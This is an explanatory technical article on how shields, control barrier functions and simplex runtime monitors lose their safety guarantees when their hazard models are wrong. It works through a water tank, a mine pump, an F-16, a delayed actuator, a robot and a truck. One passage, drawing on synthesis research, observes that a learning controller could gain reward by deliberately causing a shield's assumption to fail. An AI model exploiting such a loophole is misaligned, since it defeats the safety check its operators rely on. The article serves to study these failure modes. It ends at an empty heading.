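# How shields and barrier functions fail when their hazard model is wrong

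## What shields, barrier functions and runtime monitors do, and what they assume

A safety filter sits between a machine's main controller and its motors, brakes or steering. It checks each action the controller proposes and changes the action if a model predicts danger. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motor racing, describes such a filter as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failures. The main controller may be a neural network, a human pilot or software too complicated to verify. If the filter is sound, the machine stays out of danger whatever the main controller proposes, so nobody has to verify that controller. A small filter is also much easier to prove sound than a large controller.

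The proofs give a conditional guarantee that the system stays in the safe set if the filter's assumptions hold. Those assumptions make up the filter's hazard model: which dangers exist, how the world moves, how sensor readings correspond to the actual situation, and which emergency action is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, points out that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation makes the guarantees invalid. Trucks, delivery drones and robotaxis have all run into dangers their safety mechanisms did not cover. The problem also matters for advanced AI, because some researchers now propose conditional proofs of this kind for it.

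A safety filter can prevent a crash when its model is right. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a safety filter the US Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

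Shields, barrier functions and runtime monitors are all based on the idea that harm can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It still satisfies the constraint "do not hit the wall", but no brakes can stop it in time. The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states in which no harm has yet happened. It contains only the states from which the machine, with its limited brakes and steering, can continue to avoid harm. The three methods differ mainly in how they find the safe set and what they do when the machine reaches its edge.

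### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from a logical specification of what must never happen and a simplified finite model of the environment, called an abstraction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and may try something harmful. Its worked example is a hot-water tank.

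The tank holds 100 litres. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The specification requires the level to stay above 0 and below 100, and the valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. In the abstraction, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed one lets in nothing, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second. Neither the specification nor the abstraction describes how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the program has to learn that itself.

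A synthesis program then combines the specification and the abstraction into a game with 602 states and two players. The environment can change the water level in any way the abstraction allows. The controller opens or closes the valve, and loses if the game reaches a state that violates the specification. The program solves the game backwards, using a method detailed in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*. It first marks the states that violate the specification. It then marks every state in which the environment has a move to a marked state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until it finds no new states. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. At run time, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of that region.

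For the tank, the computed shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 is safe in itself, but an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds and may let in 2 litres per second while nobody draws any water, so the level could reach 100. Alshiekh and colleagues call this planning ahead "the true power of synthesis" and compare it to a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall.

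Designers can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. They can also relax the worst-case view of the environment, because a delivery drone, for instance, may be unable to rule out every collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps can still be kept below a threshold. The overview shows with a small example that, because this check starts afresh at every step, a learner may repeatedly take a small permitted risk, and the total risk can exceed the threshold.

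In the game, the controller wins automatically if the environment ever makes a move that the abstraction rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because a shield needs to work only in environments that match its abstraction. They therefore prove that the specification can be violated only after the environment has deviated from the abstraction.

### Control barrier functions

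A finite game suits a valve with two settings. Cars and aircraft move continuously, and for them engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is non-negative on the safe set and zero on its boundary. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, describe the machine by the equation dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u is the control input, f gives the motion without any input, and g gives the effect of the input. The filter then requires

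dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a positive constant times h. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so it never drops below zero. (Some of the literature reverses the sign. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, make h negative on the safe side.)

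The car and the wall show how this works in numbers. Suppose the car can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. At distance d from the wall and speed v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so a suitable function, in essence the one that Hobbs and colleagues use, is h = 2d − v². Its rate of change is −2v(1 + u), where u is the car's acceleration. If α(h) is simply h, the condition becomes

u ≤ −1 + h/(2v).

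At 10 metres and 2 metres per second, h is 16 and the limit on u is 3, which is more than the car can reach, so the filter doesn't change the driver's command. At 10 metres and 4 metres per second, h is 4 and the limit is −0.5, so the car has to brake at half strength or harder. When h reaches zero, the car has to brake at full strength.

At each instant, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the input closest to the proposed one among all inputs that satisfy the condition. It therefore leaves a proposed input unchanged if that input already satisfies the condition. Alan and colleagues simulate a pendulum whose ordinary controller brings it upright but lets it leave the permitted range of angles and speeds on the way. With the filter, the pendulum reaches the upright position without leaving that range.

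Finding h is the hard part. The distance to the wall does not work for the car, because its rate of change is −v however hard the driver brakes at that instant, so the condition puts no limit on the brakes. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that a geometric constraint may not guarantee that any input exists to prevent a later violation. A good h has to encode what the machine can physically do, which is how the dynamics enter the proof. The theorem applies to f and g as written down. Alan and colleagues list several reasons why a real vehicle may not receive the input that the filter commands, including delays, saturation and noise in the actuators, and derive a bound on how far safety then degrades.

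### Runtime monitors and the simplex architecture

A runtime monitor checks a running system for signs of danger or of a broken assumption, and can trigger a fallback action. Runtime monitors are best known for their role in the simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes this as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. Designers have to create a new switching rule for each system.

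The architecture began as a way to make industrial software safer to upgrade. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because one bug in an upgrade could stop the plant. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but copies share their design errors. Voting also hinders upgrades, because a better program on a minority of the machines is outvoted, while a faulty one on the majority brings the system down. Sha and his co-authors proposed combining programs that differ in design and performance but all meet the same safety requirements. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, described the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another.

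The 1995 report also sorts the states of a plant into three kinds. Operational states are those that normal work requires, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between them as a margin. Sha and his co-authors assume that the plant's states are "observable and controllable", meaning that sensors can reveal which state the plant is in and the controls can move it to a better one.

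Auto GCAS fits the pattern. The pilot is the high-performance controller, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The monitor predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow and starts it when that path meets the stored terrain profile plus a buffer. It does not evaluate the pilot's own route. Kim and colleagues find the same structure in a family of filters that evaluate safety by whether a backup manoeuvre is feasible, not by whether the main controller would continue to operate safely. They are mostly concerned that such filters intervene too often, but the design also relies heavily on the backup.

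False alarms, however, are a reason to intervene later. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot, interviewed during development, thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew at the ground and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers chose a margin of 1.5 seconds, so that an automatic recovery would begin only after an alert pilot would already have acted. A filter that people will tolerate has to wait until quite late, which leaves little room for error in the model.

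### The four parts of a hazard model

The three mechanisms look different on paper, but each needs the same four kinds of information.

| Part of the hazard model | Shield | Barrier function | Simplex architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed hazards | the specification | the states where h is negative | the boundary the monitor checks |
| Dynamics | the abstraction | f, g and the limits on u | the predicted path of the machine |
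| Sensing | the translation from observations to model states | the measured state x | the sensors that feed the monitor |
| Fallback action | the replacement for a blocked action | an available input that satisfies the condition | the backup controller |

**Listed hazards.** Auto GCAS compares a flight path with terrain data, which doesn't include other aircraft, so a pull-up that clears a ridge could in principle end in a midair collision. The Air Force has a separate system for midair collisions, which considers nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated version that accounts for both dangers when it picks an escape, but they note that integration greatly increases cost and lengthens the schedule. Shields are also limited to the hazards in their model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not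 protect against reaching it.

**Dynamics.** *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) uses the example of a vehicle that moves from dry asphalt to a low-friction patch. Suppose the car from the barrier-function example reaches such a patch 10 metres from the wall, at 4 metres per second, and the patch halves its braking. The filter still computes a positive value, h = 4, because its model assumes the car can stop in 8 metres, but the car now needs 16. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from then on, it hits the wall at about 2.4 metres per second.

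**Sensing.** If an F-16's inertial navigation system failed and reported the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, even with perfect terrain data and a perfect manoeuvre. Its designers therefore added hardware and software checks, and the system must not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Shields have the same problem in the translation function, which turns raw observations into states of the abstract model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a software library in which the user supplies that function. If a person in a camera image is misclassified as a shadow, no part of the game-solving can detect the error.

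**Fallback action.** Pulling up is a good response to rising ground but dangerous close behind a tanker, so the requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic recovery during aerial refuelling. They also forbid it during landings and at very low speed. The requirements rank doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Less engineering has gone into the fallback action of a shield. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice of action to the user and suggest doing nothing or braking as simple options, though whether braking is safe depends on what is behind or under the vehicle.

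The four parts can also fail together. A monitor and the controller it supervises may read the same sensor or run on the same processor, so one fault can disable both. For that reason, *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* says a safety case for a simplex system should analyse shared sensors, power, processors and timing. The safety case should also give evidence that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system in the safe set. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, similarly says that correct optimisation is not enough without fresh state estimates, justified uncertainty bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

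### Parameter errors and omitted hazards

A hazard model can include the right quantity but give it the wrong value, or it can omit the quantity altogether. Engineers' options for dealing with the error depend heavily on which kind it is.

Suppose the real inflow in the water tank example can reach 3 litres per second, but the abstraction allows only 2. The shield permits opening the valve at 93 litres, 9 litres arrive in the next three seconds, and the tank overflows. This is a parameter error, and the repair is routine once someone has measured the inflow. Engineers put the new bound into the abstraction and recompute the shield, which then forbids opening the valve above 90 litres. This leaves the learner with less freedom. Engineers can also widen the bounds in advance, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that explicitly include uncertainty for this purpose, but someone still has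 to decide how wide the bounds should be.

Suppose instead that the heater's thermostat sticks and the water boils. Neither the specification nor the abstraction includes temperature, so no state of the game represents scalding water and the shield blocks no action because of it. This is an omitted hazard, and wider bounds on the flow, a faster solver or a more careful proof would not help.

The two also differ in how easily they can be detected. If the tank gains 3 litres in one second, which its abstraction rules out, a monitor that compares predictions with measurements could raise an alarm before the overflow. But the water can boil while its level still matches the abstraction's prediction. An omitted hazard like this may cause no discrepancy in any quantity the system tracks until the harm occurs.

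The line between them is not always sharp. If a filter's model includes a braking limit, ice on the road is a parameter error, even if the designers never thought about ice, because ice lowers that limit. A conservative bound can therefore cover dangers nobody listed, but only if they affect a variable in the model. A person trapped under the car does not change the braking limit, so a bound on braking does not cover that danger.

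### What actually runs in vehicles

Formally computed shields are rare in deployed vehicles. Pranger and Könighofer wrote in 2026 that shielding had seen few applications even in reinforcement-learning research, because accessible tools were lacking and most practitioners don't have the expertise to build the environment model. Their library addresses the lack of tools, but users still need that expertise outside a set of grid-world environments. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the early applications were in computer games, and the more recent work in robotics and autonomous driving is "first steps". Barrier functions are somewhat further along on hardware, with experiments on drones, robot arms and walking robots. Researchers originally proposed them with cars in mind, yet Alan and colleagues presented their 2022 truck as the first experimental use on an automotive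 system.

Most of the evidence from public roads concerns systems less formal than shields and barrier functions. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the robotaxi that dragged one in San Francisco relied on hazard checks and fallback manoeuvres that engineers had designed and tuned without a formal proof of safety. Their failures are relevant to the assumptions behind proofs about shields, though they cannot refute the proofs themselves. The engineers of these cars also had to decide which dangers to check for, how other road users would move, how to interpret the sensor data, and whether stopping or pulling over would be safe.

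## What the proofs promise once an assumption is false

How a safety filter behaves when one of its assumptions is false depends heavily on its design. Some barrier-function controllers come with a formula for how far safety can degrade. A shield may stop restricting the machine altogether. If the hazard model omits a danger, a wider safety margin can cause a collision.

### The mine pump

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard test problem for synthesis programs. A controller runs a pump in a mine. It has to remove water before the mine floods, but a running pump can ignite methane. Time passes in steps, and the specification consists of two guarantees and two assumptions:

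- Guarantee: if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- Guarantee: if methane is present, the pump is off at the next step.
- Assumption: if the pump has run for two steps in a row, the water is not high at the step after.
- Assumption: high water and methane never occur together.

If the water is high, the last assumption rules out methane, so only the first guarantee applies and the pump has to run. If methane is present, the same assumption rules out high water, and the pump has to be off. If neither is present, both guarantees allow the pump to be on or off. A simple controller then keeps it off, while a shield leaves the decision to the learning program, which might run the pump when electricity is cheap. At least one action is permitted in every case, so the controller can keep both guarantees forever.

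If methane seeps in while the water is high, the first guarantee requires the pump to run at the next step and the second requires it to be off, so no action satisfies both. The shield permits an action if this statement is true: if the mine is in the winning region and the environment has moved as assumed, then the action satisfies the guarantees. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. The condition is false here, so the statement is true whether the pump runs or stops, and the shield has no basis for blocking either action. Georgescu and his co-authors call the shield's behaviour in this situation undefined.

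The simple controller has the same problem. Its strategy has three lines: if there is methane, switch the pump off; if the water is high, switch it on; otherwise, switch it off. When there is methane and the water is high, a computer that executes the lines in order will switch the pump off and then on again, risking an explosion. A computer that stops at the first line that applies will leave the pump off, and the water will rise, risking a flood. Nobody chose between these risks, because the strategy was designed on the assumption that methane and high water would never occur together.

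The designers needed to assume that high water and methane never coincide, although Georgescu and his co-authors say they include the assumption for simplicity. Without it, no controller can satisfy both guarantees, and a synthesis program would report that the specification is unrealisable. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) observe that engineers typically add assumptions only as needed. The assumptions in a finished specification therefore tend to be those the guarantees require, and when one fails there is often no fully safe action.

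### Why a violation comes only after a broken abstraction

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation of the specification can come only after a deviation from the abstraction. Their proof uses two automata, simple machines that process the observations and actions one step at a time. One enters an error state when the sequence violates the specification, and the other does so when the sequence contains something that the abstraction rules out.

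Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction automaton. The controller loses only in a pair where the specification automaton is in error and the abstraction automaton is not. Every other pair is safe by definition, including those where both are in error. Since the shield permits only actions that keep the play inside the winning region, a losing pair never occurs. So if the specification automaton reaches its error state, the abstraction automaton must already be in its own or enter it at the same step.

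Larger deviations give less warning. In the water tank with the underestimated inflow, the abstraction automaton enters its error state one second after the valve opens, and the level passes 100 litres two seconds later, so an alarm connected to the automaton would have given two seconds' warning. If a surge had added 10 litres in a single second, the automaton would have entered its error state just as the level passed 100 litres, and the alarm would have given no warning.

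The shield itself does not act on the warning. Once the abstraction has failed, the controller has already won the game, so no later action can lose it and the shield blocks nothing, even if the deviation was harmless. Suppose someone empties a 3-litre bucket into the tank when it holds 50 litres, and the tank then behaves exactly as modelled. An hour later the learning program can open the valve at 99 litres, and the shield will not block it. An engineer could easily add a rule that resets the automaton or shuts the valve, but the theorem doesn't require one.

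The proof is also limited to the labels that the shield receives, such as the reported water level, which may differ from the actual level. Suppose the gauge sticks at 60 litres. The abstraction allows the level to stay constant when the valve is open, because an inflow of 1 litre per second can match an outflow of 1, and when the valve is closed, because users may draw nothing. The stuck reading therefore never contradicts the abstraction. The tank can overflow while both automata remain out of their error states, and no alarm that relies on the abstraction automaton would sound.

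*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that applies shields to simulated driving, calls reliance on a predefined game model "a fundamental limitation" of the method. Once the environment diverges from that model, the shield has to react to situations that were unreachable in the game.

### Ranking the ways to fail

Bloem and colleagues attribute the problem to the form of the specification. Standard synthesis treats "assumptions imply guarantees" as either satisfied or not, and it is violated only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. Their example is a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, a synthesised controller may stop serving all planes, because the false assumption means the specification is satisfied whatever the controller does next. They would much prefer a controller that ignores the extra plane or responds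 a little more slowly.

A different scoring of the outcomes removes some of this freedom. The numbers below only rank the outcomes, and a higher one is better.

| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Error-resilient synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions true, guarantees kept | 1 | 2 |
| Assumptions false, guarantees kept | 1 | 2 |
| Assumptions false, guarantees broken | 1 | 1 |
| Assumptions true, guarantees broken | 0 | 0 |

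The second column favors controllers that keep their guarantees after an assumption has failed, when they still can. One method in this family produces a controller that keeps all its guarantees as long as no more than k violations occur between sufficiently long periods without any. A tank shield with k = 1 would therefore keep its guarantees after the bucket.

The mine pump is harder, because no action keeps both guarantees. Robust synthesis tries to keep the damage proportional to the violation of the assumption. For safety properties, a natural measure is the number of time steps in which a property is violated. By that measure, one step of pumping in methane is as bad as one step of leaving high water alone, although the two harms are not equally serious. Someone has to rank the harms, and can do so only for combinations they have thought of. Georgescu and his co-authors use a program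 to rewrite the specification while the system runs, but this too starts from a violation that a checker can express in the existing variables.

Bloem and colleagues also point out that a controller can satisfy its specification by causing an assumption to be violated. They compare it to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured, and who can keep his promise by injuring a player near the end. In one of their formal examples, a controller must grant every request, on the assumption that requests keep coming but that no request is repeated before a grant. If the controller grants nothing, the environment cannot satisfy both parts of the assumption, so the specification is satisfied. A common refinement removes this particular loophole by requiring the controller to maintain its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment satisfies its safety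 assumptions. But a shield that permits everything after a violation could still, in principle, give a learning program a reason to cause one, if the unrestricted actions earn more reward.

### How far a barrier function can fall

Barrier functions degrade more gradually, at least when the error acts through the controls. If the machine receives u + d instead of the commanded input u, the disturbance d adds a·d to the rate of change of h, where a is the rate at which one unit of input changes h. If |d| never exceeds δ, the disturbance lowers the rate of change of h by at most |a|δ.

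Alan and colleagues compensate by tightening the condition that the filter imposes. Taking α as a positive constant, the filter now requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh + a²/ε,

where ε is a positive number that the designer picks. This condition concerns the rate of change that the model predicts. The real rate also includes the disturbance, so all one can be sure of is

dh/dt ≥ −αh + a²/ε − |a|δ.

Completing the square gives a lower limit for the last two terms:

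a²/ε − |a|δ = (|a|/√ε − δ√ε/2)² − εδ²/4 ≥ −εδ²/4.

The value of a has dropped out. What remains is

dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4.

When h has fallen to −εδ²/(4α), the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. A machine that starts in the safe set may leave it, but h stays at or above this level. Alan and colleagues call this property input-to-state safety. The possible fall below zero quadruples if the disturbance doubles, and halves if ε is halved.

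Their simulated pendulum shows how much the safe set grows. With α = 0.2, δ = 0.75 and ε = 0.15, the formula gives a lowest possible h of about −0.105. For a pendulum momentarily at rest, the original safe set allows a tilt of 14.3 degrees, and the enlarged set allows 15.1. A designer can decide whether the extra 0.8 degrees is acceptable. In the simulation, the modified filter did better than its guarantee and kept the pendulum inside the original safe set, while the unmodified filter let it leave by a wide margin.

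A smaller ε tightens the bound but makes the filter intervene earlier and more strongly. The bound also requires a value for δ and assumes that the disturbance enters where the input does, and the mathematics can supply neither. The theorem therefore does not cover a gust that pushes the machine in a direction its motors cannot oppose. Even when both conditions hold, the bound may be too large to be useful, as Alan and colleagues found for some settings on a real truck.

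### An unmodelled delay

An actuator that responds late looks like a minor parameter error. Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, show in a simulation that it can defeat a barrier function whose proof is otherwise correct. A point mass travels from left to right past a round obstacle of radius 1.5. The function h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus 1.5². A force changes the velocity of the mass at once but its position only later, so the filter has to constrain the second derivative of h. With α = 5 the condition is

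h″ ≥ −25h − 10h′.

This works if the force takes effect immediately. If h′ + 5h starts non-negative, the condition keeps it non-negative, so h falls no faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero. In the simulation without delay, the mass goes around the obstacle as intended.

Seiler and colleagues then delay the force by 0.13 seconds and leave the filter unchanged. The filter still computes the right push for the current position, but the mass receives it 0.13 seconds late. As the mass approaches the obstacle, the delayed push is too weak, so the mass comes closer than planned. The filter then commands a stronger push, but by the time it takes effect, the mass is already moving outward and the push is too strong. The filter then reduces the push, again too late. The inputs oscillate for as long as the filter is active, roughly from 25 to 32 seconds into the run. Because the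 filter is meant to hold the mass close to the boundary, some of the inward swings cross it. The violations are small at this delay and grow with longer delays.

A rough calculation shows why such a short delay is enough. While the filter is active and the mass moves slowly, h approximately follows

h″(t) = −25h(t − τ) − 10h′(t − τ),

where τ is the delay. Standard stability analysis of this equation puts the critical delay at about 0.129 seconds. Below it the oscillations die out, and above it they grow. The simulated 0.13 seconds is just past the threshold. A less aggressive filter, with a smaller α, would tolerate a longer delay, but it would also begin to steer the mass away earlier.

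One can write the delay as an input disturbance, w(t) = u(t − τ) − u(t), but the bound from the previous derivation is hard to apply because w depends on the filter's own commands. It is zero while the command is constant and can reach twice the command's size when the command swings from one extreme to the other. A value of δ measured while commands are steady would therefore be far too low when they oscillate. Seiler and colleagues instead bound the accumulated energy of w relative to the commands that produced it, for any delay between zero and 0.13 seconds. Their redesigned filter oscillates less and takes a wider path around the obstacle. The new guarantee holds only if the filter's optimisation problem has a solution at every instant, which they cannot prove in general.

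So engineers can recover a guarantee here as well, even though the original model omitted the delay. This is possible because the delay acts on a quantity in the model and someone could name a longest plausible delay.

### An object that the model leaves out

No comparable bound exists for an omitted hazard, and a simple constructed example shows why. A small robot travels along a straight line at height 1.2. A round object with a true radius of 1 is centred at the origin, but the designers do not quite trust their measurement and model its radius as 1.5. A second object, missing from the model, fills everything above height 1.4 near x = 0. The planned path is clear and passes between the two objects, 0.2 from each.

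The filter uses h = x² + y² − 1.5². On the planned path at x = 0, h = 1.44 − 2.25 = −0.81, so the filter treats the path as a collision and steers the robot up and around the enlarged circle. The robot needs a height of at least 1.5 at x = 0 to keep h from becoming negative, and it enters the second object on the way there.

The value of h stays at or above zero until the impact. Every step of the proof remains valid, and a log of the filter's variables would show a successful avoidance. The robot would have passed safely without the filter. If the model had used the true radius, h on the planned path would have been 0.44 at x = 0, and a filter with a suitably large α would have left the path unchanged.

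The outcome depends on the margin in an awkward way:

| Modelled radius | What the filter does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 | leaves the robot on its planned path, if α is large enough | clear |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | lifts the robot slightly | clear |
| above 1.4 | lifts the robot into the second object | collision |

With input-to-state safety, a designer can reduce the possible damage by choosing a smaller ε. Here the same choice pushes the robot further from the first object and deeper into the second. The designer can't detect this from the model, because the formula for h has no term for the second object. Likewise, the wider path that Seiler and colleagues obtain is an improvement only if the extra space it uses is empty.

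The example is contrived, and its result depends on the geometry. A robot that could only brake would have stopped 0.9 short of x = 0 and touched nothing. In open surroundings extra margin usually helps, because most nearby space is free. The example doesn't show how often extra margin causes harm, but it does refute the general claim that a more conservative filter is at least as safe as a less conservative one. That claim is true for the listed hazards, but for any others it depends on what lies in the direction the filter pushes the robot.

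### Learning the model from data

Designers could try to discover the missing parts of a model by collecting data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample what happens after each action in each state and put an interval around the probability of every possible next state. They then compute a shield that works for the worst probabilities within those intervals. The shield keeps the risk of a violation below a chosen threshold if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, and the designer can set how confident to be that they do. More data narrow the intervals, which makes the shield less restrictive.

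This remedy works well for parameter errors. It is much weaker against omissions, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note. If a transition never appears in the samples, its interval still includes probabilities above zero. After 20,000 samples, the most they took for any action in any state, a single interval at 95 percent confidence still extends to about 1 in 5,400. The data alone can never prove that the transition is impossible. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, so that a large enough sample would almost certainly have included it. But a rare hazard's probability may be below that minimum.

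Even this workaround works only if the model can represent the hazard. The sampling procedure counts transitions between states the designers defined. In the water tank, more sampling would never add a state for boiling water, because each sample records only the water level and the valve position.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds a shield for machines whose neural networks sometimes make perception errors. It uses labelled data to estimate how often the network reports each observation in each true state, again with intervals. The paper proves that the intervals contain the true rates with probability at least λ. If they do, each action that the shield permits is safe in the true state with at least a chosen probability, where "safe" is defined by a shield designed for perfect perception. The proof assumes that the machine's dynamics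 are known exactly.

Safety guarantees rarely include the chance that part of their own model is wrong, and including it is useful. But λ covers only random sampling error. If the designers collected their images in clear weather and the machine later runs in fog, the error rates themselves change. Scarbro and Mangal call this deployment shift and guard against it "to the extent that is feasible." The intervals allow for small changes, but λ does not account for large ones.

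### The probability that the model fails

One inequality applies to all these guarantees. Harm can occur while the model holds or after it has failed, so

P(harm) = P(harm given the model holds) × P(model holds) + P(harm given the model fails) × P(model fails).

No probability exceeds 1, so replacing P(model holds) and P(harm given the model fails) by 1 can only increase the right-hand side:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given the model holds) + P(model fails).

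Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is one in a billion if the model holds, and that the model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong in some way that matters. If both figures cover the same period, such as one year of operation, adding them gives an upper limit of 1.0000001 percent on the probability of harm. This is about ten million times the figure in the proof, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would still leave the limit at about 1 percent.

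This is an upper limit, and the actual risk may be much lower, because many model failures do no harm. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same decomposition to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk and gives an example with more cautious numbers. In the example, the reported probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument behind that figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of occurring. The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

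When the reported risk is one in a billion, allowing for flaws in the argument raises the total estimate, because almost any probability one might assign in the flawed case is higher than that. For most estimates, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported.

The probability of a flaw is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, but this is only a loose guide for hazard models. Their division of an argument into its theory, model and calculations, each of which can fail separately, is more helpful. Synthesis programs and formal proofs greatly reduce errors in the calculations, but they don't correct errors in the model. The calculations were correct in the mine, delayed actuator and two-object examples.

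The full equation also shows that, once the proof is good enough, engineers can reduce risk by making the model less likely to fail or by making its failure less harmful. Error-resilient synthesis and input-to-state safety serve the second purpose. Ord and colleagues add that a second argument reduces the remaining risk if it is independent of the first. Independence is hard to achieve for a safety filter. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, recommends separate checks on actions for cases where the planner and its world model share an error, but adds that shields and filters make their own assumptions about the state, the model and its uncertainty. In the two-object example, a second filter with the same map would have approved the same detour.

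## Barrier functions tested on real vehicles and robots

The formula for how far h can fall below zero requires a value for the largest disturbance, and engineers usually have to run the machine to get one. Alan and colleagues did so with a heavy truck. Their filter kept a safe distance in simulation, but didn't on the real truck until they redesigned it. Other groups have flown small quadrotors in wind that was stronger than their filters were designed for, or that their models left out.

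### A truck that braked too late

The truck was a class-8 tractor, the heaviest class on American roads, without a trailer. It followed a vehicle that broadcast its position, speed and acceleration by radio. The model has three variables: the gap D between the bumpers, the truck's speed v and the lead vehicle's speed v_L. They change according to

dD/dt = v_L − v,
dv/dt = u,
dv_L/dt = a_L,

where u is the acceleration that the truck's computer commands and a_L is the acceleration of the lead vehicle. The second equation assumes that the truck accelerates exactly as commanded, with no delay. Alan and colleagues knew that this was a simplification. They ignored air drag and rolling resistance because both only slow the truck, which makes the model more cautious. They also relied on a fixed conversion from the commanded acceleration to a torque at the axle.

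The barrier function is h = D − ρ, where ρ is the smallest safe gap in metres:

ρ = 2 + 1.1v + 0.6v_L + 0.03(v² − v·v_L − v_L²).

When both vehicles stand still, ρ is 2 metres. When both travel at 16 metres per second (about 36 miles per hour), it is 21.5 metres. The design assumes that the lead vehicle never exceeds 20 metres per second and never brakes harder than 10 metres per second squared. It places no limit on how hard the truck can brake.

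An ordinary cruise controller, designed for comfort and fuel economy, drives the truck, and the filter intervenes only when the barrier condition requires harder braking. In the simulated test, both vehicles started at 16 metres per second, 27.4 metres apart, and the lead vehicle braked hard to a stop. The truck stopped without a crash with or without the filter, but the barrier function h stayed at or above zero only when the filter was on.

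Alan and colleagues then repeated the test on the real truck, with a person steering. Human drivers never brake exactly the same way twice, so the team recorded one hard stop and streamed its position, speed and acceleration to the truck as if from a lead vehicle. A real vehicle also drove ahead to make the runs easier to visualise, but the team calculated h from the recording.

Both the ordinary controller and the filter consistently let h fall below zero. Failure here means that the truck came closer than ρ allows, not necessarily that it collided. The collision pictured in the paper happened in a run that used the ordinary controller alone.

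The filter failed because the truck braked noticeably later than the computer commanded. This lag arose because the fixed conversion to torque didn't capture how the truck's engine and brakes behave. Commanded and actual acceleration differed by up to about 4 metres per second squared. When Alan and colleagues added the measured difference to their simulation, the simulated filter failed too, so the lag was enough to explain the failure on the truck.

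### The redesign and its cost

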